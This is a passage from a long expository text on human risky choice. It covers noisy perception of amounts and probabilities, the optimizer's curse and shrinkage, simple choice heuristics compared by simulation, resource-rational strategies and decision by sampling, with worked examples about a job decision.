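As the model predicts, the students' choices depended mainly on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, with a small departure at $31.40. The model also fitted the choices better than standard models in which people calculate a curved utility exactly and then add a random error. Students whose choices were more random also tended to be more averse to risk. The standard models don't predict this, because they treat randomness and risk aversion as separate traits. In a replication by Garcia and colleagues, people who were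 worse at comparing clouds of dots also made more random and more cautious choices between gambles.

If noise causes the caution, adding noise should increase it. In several experiments, people took fewer risks while holding a string of letters or digits in memory, although one team found that this mostly made choices more random. But when Charles Holt and Susan Laury raised real stakes to hundreds of dollars, people became more cautious, which the noise model alone doesn't predict. Khaw and colleagues reply that ordinary curvature of utility may begin to matter for amounts that large.

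The direction of the bias also depends on what people expect. The model assumes that people treat the prize and the sure amount as unrelated draws from the same distribution, so they pull their estimate of the ratio between them towards 1. But in the experiment the prize was never smaller than the sure amount and was typically twice as large. Someone who had learned this should pull their estimate towards 2. If they still kept 0.8 of the ratio's distance from 2 on the logarithmic scale, their threshold would be about 1.66, slightly below the fair 1.72, and they would seem to like risk. The theory therefore explains the students' caution only if they hadn't learned the pattern or didn't use it.

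The same model predicts the opposite attitude to losses. A loss that is twice as large seems less than twice as bad, so people prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $500. As a result, someone can rank the same two prospects differently depending on how they are described. Suppose you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. Now suppose you instead receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between being $1,500 richer for certain and having an even chance of being $1,000 or $2,000 richer. When Kahneman and Tversky posed a version of this problem, most people took the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Expected utility theory assigns one value to each final state, but a noisy mind estimates the quantities in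 the description before it combines them.

### Finer precision for common amounts

The noise can be greater for some quantities than for others. According to efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience, the brain has a limited capacity to tell quantities apart and uses most of it on the quantities it encounters most often. *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (Frydman and Jin, 2020) illustrates this with gambles. If all the prizes someone sees are between $15 and $25, they can easily tell $20 from $21. If the prizes range from $5 to $35, the same capacity has to cover three times the range, so the extra dollar is harder to notice.

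In their first experiment, participants made choices in a narrow-range and a wide-range condition, and thirty of the choices were the same in both. In those thirty choices, raising the sure amount by $1 increased the probability that people chose it by 18.6% in the narrow condition and 13.7% in the wide one. People also decided faster in the narrow condition. In a second task, participants said whether a number was above or below a reference number, and they were faster and more accurate with numbers they had seen often. Noise in the two tasks was modestly correlated across people (a rank correlation of 0.30).

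The second experiment kept the range the same but made either large or small amounts more common. People took more risks when large amounts were common, as one would expect if they had become better at telling large amounts apart. Recent experience changed how much risk people accepted in identical choices, so a single curve relating money to utility can't describe their choices in both conditions. Frydman and Jin point out that several other theories also predict the result of the first experiment, including one in which people judge an amount by comparing it with a few others from memory.

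Adapting to a wider range doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. In one version of Khaw and colleagues' model, the noise grows in proportion to the range, so ν is always the same fraction of σ. β and the threshold therefore don't change. People choose more erratically in dollar terms, but on average they demand the same premium for taking a risk. If Ruth spends a month looking at salaries between £20,000 and £200,000, she may fail to notice a £2,000 difference between Leeds and Cardiff. She could avoid this by writing both salaries down and subtracting.

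### Why a 5% chance can seem like 14%

Noise can distort probabilities even if the mind doesn't try to correct for it. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that people judge how likely something is by counting cases in memory, and that they misread each case with a small probability d. Suppose Ruth remembers 100 winter days in Leeds, 5 of them snowy, and misreads one day in ten. On average she correctly counts 4.5 of the snowy days, but she also counts 9.5 of the other 95 as snowy. Her estimate is 14%. In general,

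average judgement = (1 − 2d)p + d

A probability of 0.95 becomes 0.86 in the same way, while 0.5 doesn't change. Any given case is equally likely to be misread in either direction, but when an event is rare, many more cases can be wrongly counted as examples of it than wrongly left out.

For some choices this does little damage. Suppose Ruth's partner has a 0.7 chance of finding work near one job and a 0.5 chance near another, and that either job is worth 76 to her if he does and 56 if he doesn't. The true expected utilities are 70 and 66. With d at 0.1, she judges the chances to be 0.66 and 0.5 on average, which gives expected utilities of 69.2 and 66. The gap is smaller, but the first job still ranks higher.

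The bias grows when she divides an outcome into several parts. If she estimates the chances of four separate ways in which Cardiff could go wrong, the sum will exceed her estimate for "something goes wrong" by 0.3, because she adds d four times instead of once. A more detailed list of disasters therefore makes a job look worse, even if it contains nothing new. People with noisy memories thus have a reason to keep their descriptions coarse.

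### Sums in which the noise cancels

Costello and Watts tested their theory with combinations of judgements in which the noise should disappear. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If people misread all four kinds of event with the same probability d, each average judgement contains one added d. The sum adds two of the judgements and subtracts the other two, so the d's cancel. For example, suppose 60% of days are cloudy, 40% are cold, 30% are both and 70% are at least one. If d is 0.1, the average judgements are 58%, 42%, 34% and 66%, and 58 + 42 − 34 − 66 is still 0.

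Costello and Watts calculated this sum from the answers of 83 people who had judged how often various kinds of weather occur in Ireland. It averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, although in 49% of cases people committed the conjunction fallacy, rating a combination such as "cloudy and cold" as more likely than one of its parts. In a second experiment with 66 people, the sum averaged −3.90 and another sum that should have been zero averaged +3.82. Costello and Watts emphasize that the two together average −0.01, but this hides departures from zero in opposite directions. In a later version of their theory, they allow for this by assuming that people misread combinations more often than single events.

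They also calculated four sums in which one d should be left over. These averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points, which suggests that people misread about a quarter of the cases they recall. Two sums that should contain 2d averaged 48.7 and 52.7. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because each is exactly the sum of two of the first four, so they had to be about twice as large.

At least one simple rule produces this cancellation, although Costello and Watts argue that people who relied on heuristics, which are simple rules that ignore part of the information, would have no reason to produce it. Suppose someone answers questions about both "A and B" and "A or B" with the average of their estimates for A and B. The first sum is then A + B minus two averages, which is always zero. If they do this half the time and answer correctly the other half, the leftover sums come to 25 points and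 they commit the conjunction fallacy about half the time, much as the participants did. But the noise theory also explains why people's estimates for single events are too close to 50%, which averaging can't do.

### Misreading or caution?

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same bias without any misreading. In their model, a person recalls or imagines n cases and counts k in which the event happens. Reporting k/n would be rash when n is small, since someone who has thrown one ball at a coconut and hit it shouldn't conclude that they will always hit it. The person therefore starts with a mild expectation that any probability is possible, which is equivalent to adding b imaginary cases on each side:

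estimate = (k + b) / (n + 2b)

After one throw and one hit, with b equal to 1, the estimate is 2/3. With eight cases and b equal to 1, a true probability of 5% gives an average estimate of 14%, the same as in the noise model with d at 0.1. The two models give the same average for a single event whenever d equals b/(n + 2b).

The two models differ in how recalling more cases affects the bias. In the Bayesian sampler, it removes most of the bias, and with 98 cases, estimates of the 5% event average 5.9%. In the noise model, it makes the estimates less scattered, but they still average 14% because the person misreads the same fraction of cases however many they recall.

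The Bayesian sampler's caution works well only if probabilities of every size are common. With eight cases and a true probability of 50%, adding the imaginary cases reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 18 percentage points to 14. With a true probability of 5%, it raises the error from 8 points to 11. Someone whose most important decisions involve rare disasters therefore needs a different starting expectation.

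To tell the models apart, Zhu and colleagues asked people about conditional probabilities, such as how likely it is to be frosty if it is icy. They chose pairs of events that usually occur together, for which the models make different predictions. Under the noise model, certain combinations of judgements should have averaged zero, but in seven of eight tests they did not. The Bayesian sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 of 59 people in this experiment and 52 of 84 in another with less closely related events. But when Zhu and colleagues compared the models with the full spread of each person's answers, the result depended on how many cases they assumed people could recall. With small samples the Bayesian sampler did better, while with larger ones the models were about equal in the first experiment and the noise model did better in the second.

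Neither formula can apply to very small probabilities that people read instead of estimating from memory. Both would make the one-in-a-million chance of a reaction to an injection seem like roughly one in ten, and hardly anyone would accept a vaccine. Khaw and colleagues suggest that for stated probabilities the noise affects the logarithm of the odds. In the simplest case, the person again shrinks the logarithm to a fraction β of its true value. If β is 0.8, a 5% chance is treated as 8.7%, and one in a million as about 16 in a million. This distortion is much smaller, but it would still reverse the earlier decision about the injection. With a benefit worth 1 and a possible reaction worth −100,000, the injection would seem to have an expected utility of −0.6 instead of 0.9.

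Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, combine noise in amounts with noise in probabilities to explain why the size of the stakes affects people's attitude to risk more when they put a dollar value on a gamble than when they choose between two options. Efficient coding seems to apply to probabilities too. Frydman and Jin, in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, found that people's valuations of gambles responded more to differences between probabilities they expected to meet often.

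### The best-looking option is usually overrated

Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest of several tends to be too high. Suppose three jobs are all truly worth 0, and Ruth's estimate of each is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She picks the job with the highest estimate. The highest of three such errors averages 0.85, so on average she overestimates the job she picks by 0.85. With thirty equally good jobs, the average overestimate would be about 2.

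James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses it to explain why the checkout queue you choose tends to be slower than you expected. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler reported a mistake in their original simulation and recalculated the size of the disappointment when three options differ in value.

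| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is different from loss. It is greatest in the first row, where the options are equally good and no choice could lose anything, so someone who is always disappointed may still be choosing as well as possible.

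The curse also affects people who imagine outcomes. When Ruth imagined one year in Leeds and one in Cardiff and picked the job in the city with the better year, the imagined year was worth 77 on average, but the job was worth only 66.

### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it. Suppose the true values of jobs like these vary around an average m with standard deviation t, and Ruth's estimates have errors with standard deviation s. She replaces an estimate e with m + k(e − m), where k is between 0 and 1. The smaller k is, the more of the noise she removes, but she also removes more of the real difference between the job and the average. Her expected squared error is

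(1 − k)²t² + k²s²

which is smallest when k = t²/(t² + s²). This has the same form as the share β that Khaw and colleagues derived for amounts of money. If the values and errors follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is the average true value of all the jobs that would have given her that estimate. This is true of whichever job comes out on top, so choosing the highest corrected estimate leads to no disappointment on average.

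If every job has the same m and the same k, shrinking can't change their order. Suppose m is 60, t and s are both 10, and Ruth's estimates are 70 for Leeds and 74 for Cardiff. Then k is 0.5 and the corrected estimates are 65 and 67, so Cardiff is still ahead. The correction matters only if she compares the offers with something she knows more precisely. If she is sure that her present job is worth 68, she should now stay in it.

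Correcting the estimates can change their order when some are noisier than others. Suppose Ruth has spent a week at the Leeds office, so s is 5, but knows Cardiff only from a brochure, so s is 20. She keeps 80% of Leeds's difference from the average of 60, but only 20% of Cardiff's. Leeds falls from 70 to 68 and Cardiff from 74 to 62.8, so she should choose Leeds. The correction can also favor the option she knows less about. If her estimates had been 50 for Leeds and 48 for Cardiff, both below average, they would rise to 52 and 57.6, and she should choose Cardiff.

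The order can also change when the options have different averages. If jobs like the one in Cardiff are usually worth 75, Ruth should correct 74 to 74.8 and choose Cardiff after all. Shrinking therefore depends on accurate expectations, and someone with the wrong expectations may reject an excellent option.

With many options, a person can learn the expectations from the estimates themselves. If the estimates for fifty jobs have a variance of 200 and the errors have a variance of 100, the true values must have a variance of about 100, so k is 0.5. Statisticians call this a hierarchical method. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used it in their original paper, and that a separate paper on decision trees used it a year later. The method wouldn't help Ruth much, because she can learn very little from two offers about how jobs in general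 vary.

She also has to consider whether her mind has already made the correction. If intuitive estimates work as Khaw and colleagues describe, her mind has shrunk them before she becomes aware of them, and shrinking them again would make her too sceptical of good offers. Her past choices offer a rough check. If, on average, they have turned out about as well as she expected, she has no reason to shrink her estimates further.

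## How often do simple rules pick the option with the highest expected utility?

Ruth could also choose a job without estimating any expected utilities. Psychologists have described many heuristics that people use instead. Suppose she has offers from Leeds, Cardiff and Hull, and how well each job turns out depends mainly on the housing market. The Cardiff firm appraises repossessed homes, so it does best in a slump.

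| | Steady market (0.5) | Boom (0.3) | Slump (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 80 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| Cardiff | 40 | 70 | 95 | 60 |
| Hull | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

If she treats the three markets as equally likely, she takes the Cardiff job, whose row averages 68.3 against 63.3 for Leeds, and loses 10 units. If she considers only the most likely market, she compares the numbers in the first column and correctly takes Leeds. If she uses maximin, which picks the option with the best worst outcome, she compares the lowest number in each row, takes Hull and loses 12 units.

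She could also follow Simon's suggestion of taking the first acceptable option, which he called satisficing. If she requires a job to reach 50 in every market, she rejects Leeds and Cardiff and takes Hull. If she requires only 30, all three jobs are acceptable, and she takes whichever she considers first.

The same table can describe a choice without risk if the columns are pay, family and commute, and the numbers in brackets measure how important each one is. Choosing by the most important attribute alone then takes the same steps as considering only the most likely outcome. Psychologists call this the lexicographic rule, or take-the-best. In a related rule, elimination by aspects, she goes through the attributes in order of importance and drops every job that scores below some cutoff. With a cutoff of 50, she drops Cardiff because of its pay and Leeds because of its commute, which leaves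 Hull.

### Trying the rules on random gambles

Which rules do best depends on the table, so researchers have tested them on thousands of random tables. In 1980 the psychologist Warren Thorngate had a computer generate sets of gambles and counted how often each rule picked the gamble with the highest expected value. The rule that ignores probabilities did so well that Thorngate thought people could often choose well without estimating probabilities carefully.

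Johnson and Payne (1984), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, showed that this conclusion depended on how the computer had generated the probabilities. Thorngate drew a random number for each outcome and divided it by the total, which tends to make the probabilities similar, especially when there are many outcomes. Johnson and Payne also tried giving the first outcome a random share of the probability, the second a random share of what remained, and so on. With this method, one outcome often gets most of the probability.

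They also ran both versions without dominated gambles. A gamble is dominated if some other gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching some. Each problem had two, four or eight gambles with two, four or eight outcomes each, and payoffs between 0 and 1,000. The table shows how often each rule picked the best gamble, averaged over problem sizes.

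| Rule | Similar probabilities | Uneven probabilities | Similar, none dominated | Uneven, none dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat outcomes as equally likely | 75% | 61% | 43% | 38% |
| Consider only the most likely outcome | 63% | 74% | 54% | 67% |
| Avoid the worst outcome | 58% | 50% | 32% | 26% |
| Choose at random | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

These are expected values, but they are also expected utilities if the payoffs are utilities. Johnson and Payne found a similar pattern when they assumed that utility rises more slowly as payoffs grow.

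When one outcome has an 80% chance, its payoff makes up most of a gamble's expected value, so the other payoffs rarely change which gamble is best. When the probabilities are similar, the most likely outcome matters barely more than the rest, and averaging all the payoffs uses more of the relevant information than looking only at that one.

A rule that misses the best option may still pick a good one. Johnson and Payne therefore also measured how much of the possible gain over random choice each rule achieved:

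(value of the rule's choice − value of a random choice) / (value of the best choice − value of a random choice)

With similar probabilities and eight gambles, the equal-probability rule found the best gamble 65% of the time but achieved 88% of the possible gain over a random choice, so most of its mistakes must have been small. It can also do worse than chance. In Ruth's table, a random choice is worth 62.7 on average, so she scores −36% by taking Cardiff.

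Every rule picked the best gamble less often once dominated options were removed. With eight gambles and uneven probabilities, the rule of avoiding the worst outcome then picked the best gamble 6% of the time, about half as often as random choice. Much of its earlier success had come from rejecting dominated gambles. I think the last two columns better represent difficult decisions, because Ruth could easily reject a job that was worse than another in every market.

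### What the rules save

To measure effort, Johnson and Payne divided each rule into small steps, such as reading a number, moving to the next one, comparing two numbers, adding or multiplying. Calculating every expected value took 145 steps on average, against 114 for the most-likely rule and 103 for the equal-probability rule. The estimated time savings are proportionally larger because some steps take longer than others. Johnson and Payne estimated, for example, that a comparison takes 0.3 seconds and a multiplication 1.2. At their estimated speeds, the full calculation would take about 72 seconds, the most-likely rule 30 and the equal-probability rule 40.

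The most-likely rule needed so many steps because each gamble had its own probabilities, so the rule had to find the most likely outcome separately for each gamble. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986), the report version of a 1988 article, gave all the options in a problem the same probabilities, as in Ruth's table. It tested ten rules on problems with two, five or eight options and two, five or eight outcomes. The percentages below show how much of the possible gain over random choice each rule achieved.

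| Rule | Steps | Similar probabilities | Uneven probabilities | Similar, none dominated | Uneven, none dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 160 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Eliminate down to three options, then calculate | 104 | 84% | 79% | 69% | 66% |
| Equal weights | 85 | 89% | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Elimination by aspects | 85 | 67% | 66% | 54% | 56% |
| Most important attribute only | 60 | 69% | 90% | 67% | 90% |
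| First acceptable option | 55 | 32% | 31% | 3% | 7% |

When one attribute matters much more than the others, deciding on that attribute alone achieves 90% of the gain with fewer than half the steps. Taking the first acceptable option scores very poorly in the simulation, which presents every option from the start and so doesn't count the effort of finding them. Someone looking for a flat would also save that effort by stopping early.

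When time is very short, the full calculation can be the worst method. With eight options and eight outcomes, it takes about 400 steps, or 50 per option, so someone with time for only 50 steps can evaluate just one option and then has to take it. When Payne and colleagues applied this 50-step limit to problems of all sizes, the full calculation achieved only 12–28% of the possible gain, while elimination by aspects, which uses a little information about every option, achieved 48–65%.

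Payne and colleagues then watched people choose among four gambles whose payoffs stayed hidden until they looked at them. When the probabilities were uneven, participants more often compared gambles one outcome at a time. With a 15-second limit, they looked at items faster, concentrated on the most important outcome and examined fewer than half as many items. In the first half of the experiment, the limit reduced their share of the possible gain from 63% to 33%. In the second half, they achieved 63% with the limit and 61% without it.

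### Working out which rule is best

The simulations compare rules that somebody had already thought of. To find the best possible rule, one needs a way to score any rule, including its cost. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, define the resource-rationality of a rule h as

RR(h) = E[U(result of using h)] − E[cost of the time and mental resources h uses]

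Both averages depend on the kinds of problems the person faces and on what their brain can do. The resource-rational rule is the one with the highest score among the rules the person could carry out.

Suppose Ruth could gain at most 20 units of utility over a random choice, and the probabilities are uneven. She gains all 20 if she does the full calculation, which takes 160 steps, and 18 if she compares the options on only the most important attribute, which takes 60. The full calculation is worth doing only if the 100 extra steps reduce her utility by less than 2 units. If ten times as much were at stake, that limit would be 20 units.

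Horvitz (2013) described this idea before it had its current name, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a conference paper first presented in 1987. He divided the value of a computation into its benefit to the decision and the loss it causes, for example by delaying a patient's treatment. He also allowed the two to interact, so the value isn't always the benefit minus the loss.

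A rule can be built up from the value of each act of looking or calculating. At every moment, the person either does one more piece of thinking, at a cost, or stops and takes the option that currently seems best. Thinking further can improve the choice only if it might change which option that is. The value of one more look is therefore

E[value of the best-looking option after the look] − value of the best-looking option now − cost of the look

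*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to a task with six gambles and four possible outcomes. Participants see how likely each outcome is, but the 24 payoffs, which average 0, are hidden, and participants give up points to reveal each one.

Suppose one outcome has probability 0.7, the payoffs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 75, and each look costs 4 points. Before any looks, every gamble seems to be worth 0. If a look shows that a gamble pays v in the most likely outcome, its estimated value becomes 0.7v. If v is negative, the participant can take another gamble instead and lose only the fee. Before the fee, the look is therefore worth

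E[max(0.7v, 0)] ≈ 0.4 × 0.7 × 75 = 21 points

where 0.4 is the average of a standard bell curve with its negative values replaced by 0. Looking at an outcome with probability 0.1 would be worth only 3 points, which is less than the fee.

Now suppose the first look reveals a payoff of 100, so that gamble is worth an estimated 70. Another gamble would help only if it were worth more than 70, and looking at its most likely payoff would improve the choice by only 2.2 points on average. That is less than the fee, so the participant should stop. The value of another look equals the fee when the best payoff so far is about 78, so the participant should check the most likely outcome of one gamble at a time and take the first gamble where it pays more than 78. This strategy is satisficing with a cutoff that is calculated rather than assumed. If the fee were 8 points per look, a payoff of 50 would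 be enough.

Considering only one look at a time can stop the search too early, because several looks together can change a decision that no single look would. Assuming that the participant will eventually learn everything can make the search go on too long. Krueger and colleagues' program combined the value of one more look, the value of knowing everything about one gamble and the value of knowing everything about all of them. It used simulated decisions to find the best weights for these three values and for the cost of looking.

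### Comparing people with the best rule

Krueger and colleagues ran the program and the experiment in fifty versions of the task, which differed in the size of the payoffs, how uneven the probabilities were, and the fee per look (from 0 to 8 points). Each of the 2,368 participants, about 47 per version, made 20 choices. The work was published as *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024).

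The researchers grouped the program's patterns of looking by similarity and found four main types. The first examines nearly everything, and the second compares all six gambles on the most likely outcome. Both were already familiar. The third, the rule in the example above, checks only the most likely outcome and stops at the first payoff that is high enough. The fourth starts the same way, then also checks the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles. Krueger and colleagues describe the last two as newly discovered, although the third combines two well-known ideas, take-the-best and satisficing.

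People used all four rules, and they usually switched between them in the same direction as the program. For example, they used the most frugal rule more often when looks were expensive and less often when the payoffs varied more. But they sometimes gambled without looking at anything, which the program never did. They did this often when the outcomes had similar probabilities.

On average, participants earned 57.1% as many points as the program. This percentage is meaningful because choosing at random without looking would earn 0 points on average. Krueger and colleagues estimated how much of the shortfall came from each of four causes.

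| Cause | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong rule for the problem | 63.0% |
| Looking too little, perhaps because looking takes effort | 23.0% |
| Carrying out the right rule badly | 7.2% |
| Not choosing the best gamble given what they had seen | 6.8% |

More than half of the first share came from choosing at random when it was worth looking at some information first. People used the information they saw fairly well, but lost most of their points by choosing a poor way to look for it or by not looking at all.

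### Rules inside the head

Clicks record what people look at on a screen, so they can't show what someone considers when thinking about a job offer. In *Heuristics in risky decision-making relate to preferential representation of information*, Russek, Moran and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of similar shortcuts in brain activity. Participants chose between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two outcomes, one of them always close to 0. Some people's choices depended mostly on the probabilities, and others' mostly on the size of the rewards.

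A picture stood for each outcome. The researchers first recorded the magnetic activity of each participant's brain as they looked at the pictures, and trained a program to recognize each picture's pattern. During the choices, the pictures disappeared before the probabilities appeared, so if a picture's pattern returned, that suggested the participant was thinking of its outcome. Among 19 participants, those who relied more on probability showed more activity for the likelier outcome, and those who relied more on reward showed more for the outcome with the larger reward.

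In a second experiment, 88 people sometimes had to report the direction of an arrow on one of the pictures instead of choosing. The researchers expected people to respond faster if they already had that picture in mind. The results agreed with the first experiment, but the correlations were weak (−0.18 for probability and −0.21 for reward) and were statistically significant only in a one-sided test of the predicted direction. The results fit the idea that a person follows a simple rule by bringing only some of the outcomes to mind. They don't show that thinking of those outcomes causes the choice, since someone who already cares more about large rewards might think of them more.

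### Who decides how to decide?

Krueger and colleagues' program tried up to 500 sets of weights for each version of the task and simulated 10,000 decisions with each set. No participant did anything like this before choosing a gamble. If Ruth tried to work out which rule to use for her job offers, she would first have to decide how much thought to give that question, and before that, how much thought to give that decision, and so on. The economist Barton Lipman's 1991 paper *How to Decide How to Decide How to…* is named after this regress.

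Johnson and Payne reply that people seldom choose a rule deliberately and instead learn over time which rules suit which problems. They admit that this is hard to learn from results, because a good gamble can turn out badly and people may never find out how the options they rejected would have turned out. But people can also learn from their own deliberations. Someone who keeps noticing that one outcome is far more likely than the rest may stop reading the others, and can check that this shortcut never picks a dominated option. Participants in Payne and colleagues' experiment improved under time pressure, which fits this account, although some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the clock.

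People can also follow strategies that someone else has calculated. Skirzyński and colleagues turned computed strategies into flowcharts and gave them to people facing three kinds of planning problem. The flowcharts improved people's decisions, and in a further experiment they helped more than training with performance feedback.

These replies end the regress, but they make the resource-rational objective a standard for judging rules rather than a procedure people follow. Krueger and colleagues accept this and note that finding the resource-rational rule is itself intractable. A habit Ruth learned by choosing groceries may therefore be a poor way to choose a job.

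### Can a cost of thinking excuse anything?

Johnson and Payne observed that once we count the effort of deciding, even circular preferences may result from a rational process. This can be an insight, but it can also be used to excuse any bad choice. If Ruth takes the Cardiff job and loses 10 units of utility, an observer can always say that the effort of comparing the jobs properly would have reduced her utility by 11.

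Krueger and colleagues' figure for looking too little has this weakness. They added a hidden cost to each look, set so that the program looked as often, on average, as people did. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply look less than they should. The preprint's abstract says that people tend to collect too little information. The abstract of *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* omits this and criticizes only people's choice of strategies.

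A fitted cost can still be tested, because the same number has to explain what the person does elsewhere. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a fee of 4 points per look, a participant stops at the first payoff above 50. That would be optimal if each look cost 8 points, so an observer might say that looking takes effort worth another 4. If so, when looks are free, the participant should continue until they find a payoff above 78. If they still stop at the first payoff above 50, that explanation is wrong.

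Researchers can also change how accurate a rule is without changing how much effort it takes. In Payne and colleagues' simulations, making the probabilities more uneven hardly affected the number of steps any rule needed, but it changed which rules were accurate. People shifted towards the more accurate rules in each case, which they would have had no reason to do if they cared only about saving effort.

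Finally, a fixed hidden cost per look explains only 23% of the shortfall that Krueger and colleagues found, while using the wrong rule explains 63%. An observer could instead set the cost high on every trial where someone gambled without looking and low on the rest, but that method would fit any set of choices and so couldn't predict them.

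## Can many small comparisons add up to one ranking of outcomes?

Choosing a job by its most important attribute takes only comparisons. Ruth has to see which salary is larger, but she doesn't need to know how much either is worth to her. In *Decision by sampling*, Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006) suggest that people judge value only by comparing, and have no inner scale that turns amounts of money into amounts of value. In their theory, a person judges a sum of money by recalling some other sums, comparing it with each, and counting how often it is larger. The theory starts from evidence that people are good at telling which of two things is louder or brighter, but bad at judging how loud or bright one thing is by itself.

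### Value as a share of comparisons won

According to the theory, the value of an amount x is

value(x) = (number of remembered amounts that x beats) / (number of remembered amounts)

Suppose someone remembers $2, $5, $8 and $15. An offer of $10 beats three of the four, so its value is 0.75. If they instead remember $2, $15, $19 and $25, the same $10 beats only one, and its value is 0.25. Raising the offer to $20 increases its value to 1 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so the extra $10 adds 0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

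This could explain why each extra pound usually seems to matter less than the last. Stewart and colleagues found that a year of payments into accounts at a British bank included many small sums and few large ones. If people's memories are similar, raising a prize from £100 to £200 moves it above many remembered sums, while raising it from £900 to £1,000 moves it above few. Payments out of the accounts leaned slightly more towards small sums, so a loss exceeds more remembered losses than an equal gain exceeds remembered gains. The theory therefore predicts that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. I find the explanation for losses less convincing, because the two distributions were very similar and people's memories may not resemble their bank statements.

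People can't recall every amount they have seen, so the value they give an amount also varies by chance. If an amount is larger than 70% of those in a person's memory, and they recall five at random, it will be larger than all five 17% of the time and larger than no more than two of them 16% of the time.

### Changing the options to change the curve

If value is a share of comparisons won, an experimenter should be able to change someone's apparent utility function by changing the amounts they see. Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, tested this with students who chose between pairs of gambles, such as a 60% chance of £200 and a certain £10. The students played a few of their choices for real, for much smaller amounts. One group saw £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500. The other saw £10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500. The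 probabilities were the same for both groups.

£200 beats four of the other five amounts in the first group's list, while £310 beats only one in the second group's. Stewart and colleagues calculated which utilities best fitted each group's choices, with the utility of £500 set at 1. The first group's utility curve rose quickly and then flattened, while the second group's rose slowly and then steepened. £200 had a higher utility in the first group than £310 had in the second. Changing the lists of probabilities or delays had similar effects on how much weight people seemed to give them. Stewart and colleagues concluded that the shape of such curves depends at least partly on the questions, not just on the person.

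Alempaki, Canic and colleagues (2019), in *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes*, give a different explanation. Stewart was one of the seven researchers, who added 14 experiments to five of the original ones, for a total of 1,880 participants. The effect reappeared in seven of eight close repetitions, but it also appeared where decision by sampling predicts it shouldn't. In four experiments, each participant saw choices from both lists mixed together, with nothing to show which list a choice came from. Everyone then had the same amounts in memory, so the theory predicts a single curve. But when the researchers separated the two kinds of choice and fitted a curve to each, the curves differed by 0.13 on average, on a scale where the top value is 1, compared with 0.19 between separate groups.

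They also compared choices directly, without fitting any curves. Some pairs of gambles appeared in both versions of an experiment, such as an 80% chance of £100 against a 20% chance of £500. In the first version, £100 was the third-highest of six amounts, and in the second it was the lowest of five. Decision by sampling predicts that more people will take the safer gamble in the first version. Across 20 such pairs, however, the odds of taking the safer gamble were about 10% lower in the first version.

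Alempaki and colleagues simulated 200 choosers who all had the same fixed utility function but made random errors. When the typical error was the same size in every choice, the original method recovered roughly the right curve from either list. When errors were larger in choices with a wider range of payoffs, it produced two different curves, much like those in the experiments. People with stable utilities could therefore have produced the original results. Alempaki and colleagues don't claim that real people choose exactly like the simulated choosers, and the effect could have several causes. But I think the fitted curves no longer give much support to decision by sampling, since the effect occurs without the proposed cause and the direct comparison points the other way.

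### How much of a ranking survives

Other evidence for context effects doesn't depend on fitted curves. The 2015 paper describes an earlier experiment by Stewart in which people first made choices using one of two sets of amounts and probabilities, then chose between a 40% chance of 75 points and a 30% chance of 100 points. The table shows how much value the better amount and the better probability should each add if an item's value is the share of the other five items it beats.

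| Earlier amounts | Earlier probabilities | 100 points instead of 75 | 40% instead of 30% | People preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 50, 75, 100, 125, 150 | 30%, 32%, 34%, 36%, 38%, 40% | 0.2 | 1 | 40% chance of 75 |
| 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% | 1 | 0.2 | 30% chance of 100 |

The earlier choices reversed people's preference, as the theory predicts. But both gambles are worth 30 points on average, so someone who only wanted points would lose nothing by switching between them. The experiment shows that context can change people's choice between options of similar value, but not that it can make them give up a much better option.

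Even if decision by sampling is right, context can't reverse the order of two outcomes that differ in only one respect. In any one set of remembered amounts, £310 exceeds at least as many as £200 does, so nobody should prefer £200 when offered both. But context can still change the sizes of the differences between outcomes, which expected utility requires.

She would have a stable scale if she compared everything with the same large set, such as every salary she has ever heard of. Small samples from that set would give varying values, but the variation would average out. The scale would shift only if the set changed, for example after a month of reading advertisements for jobs with similar salaries. She might want to correct the shift once she noticed it, in which case it would count as a capacity limit. But Stewart and colleagues leave open the possibility that there is no "true" curve for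 her to return to.

### How wavering measures distance

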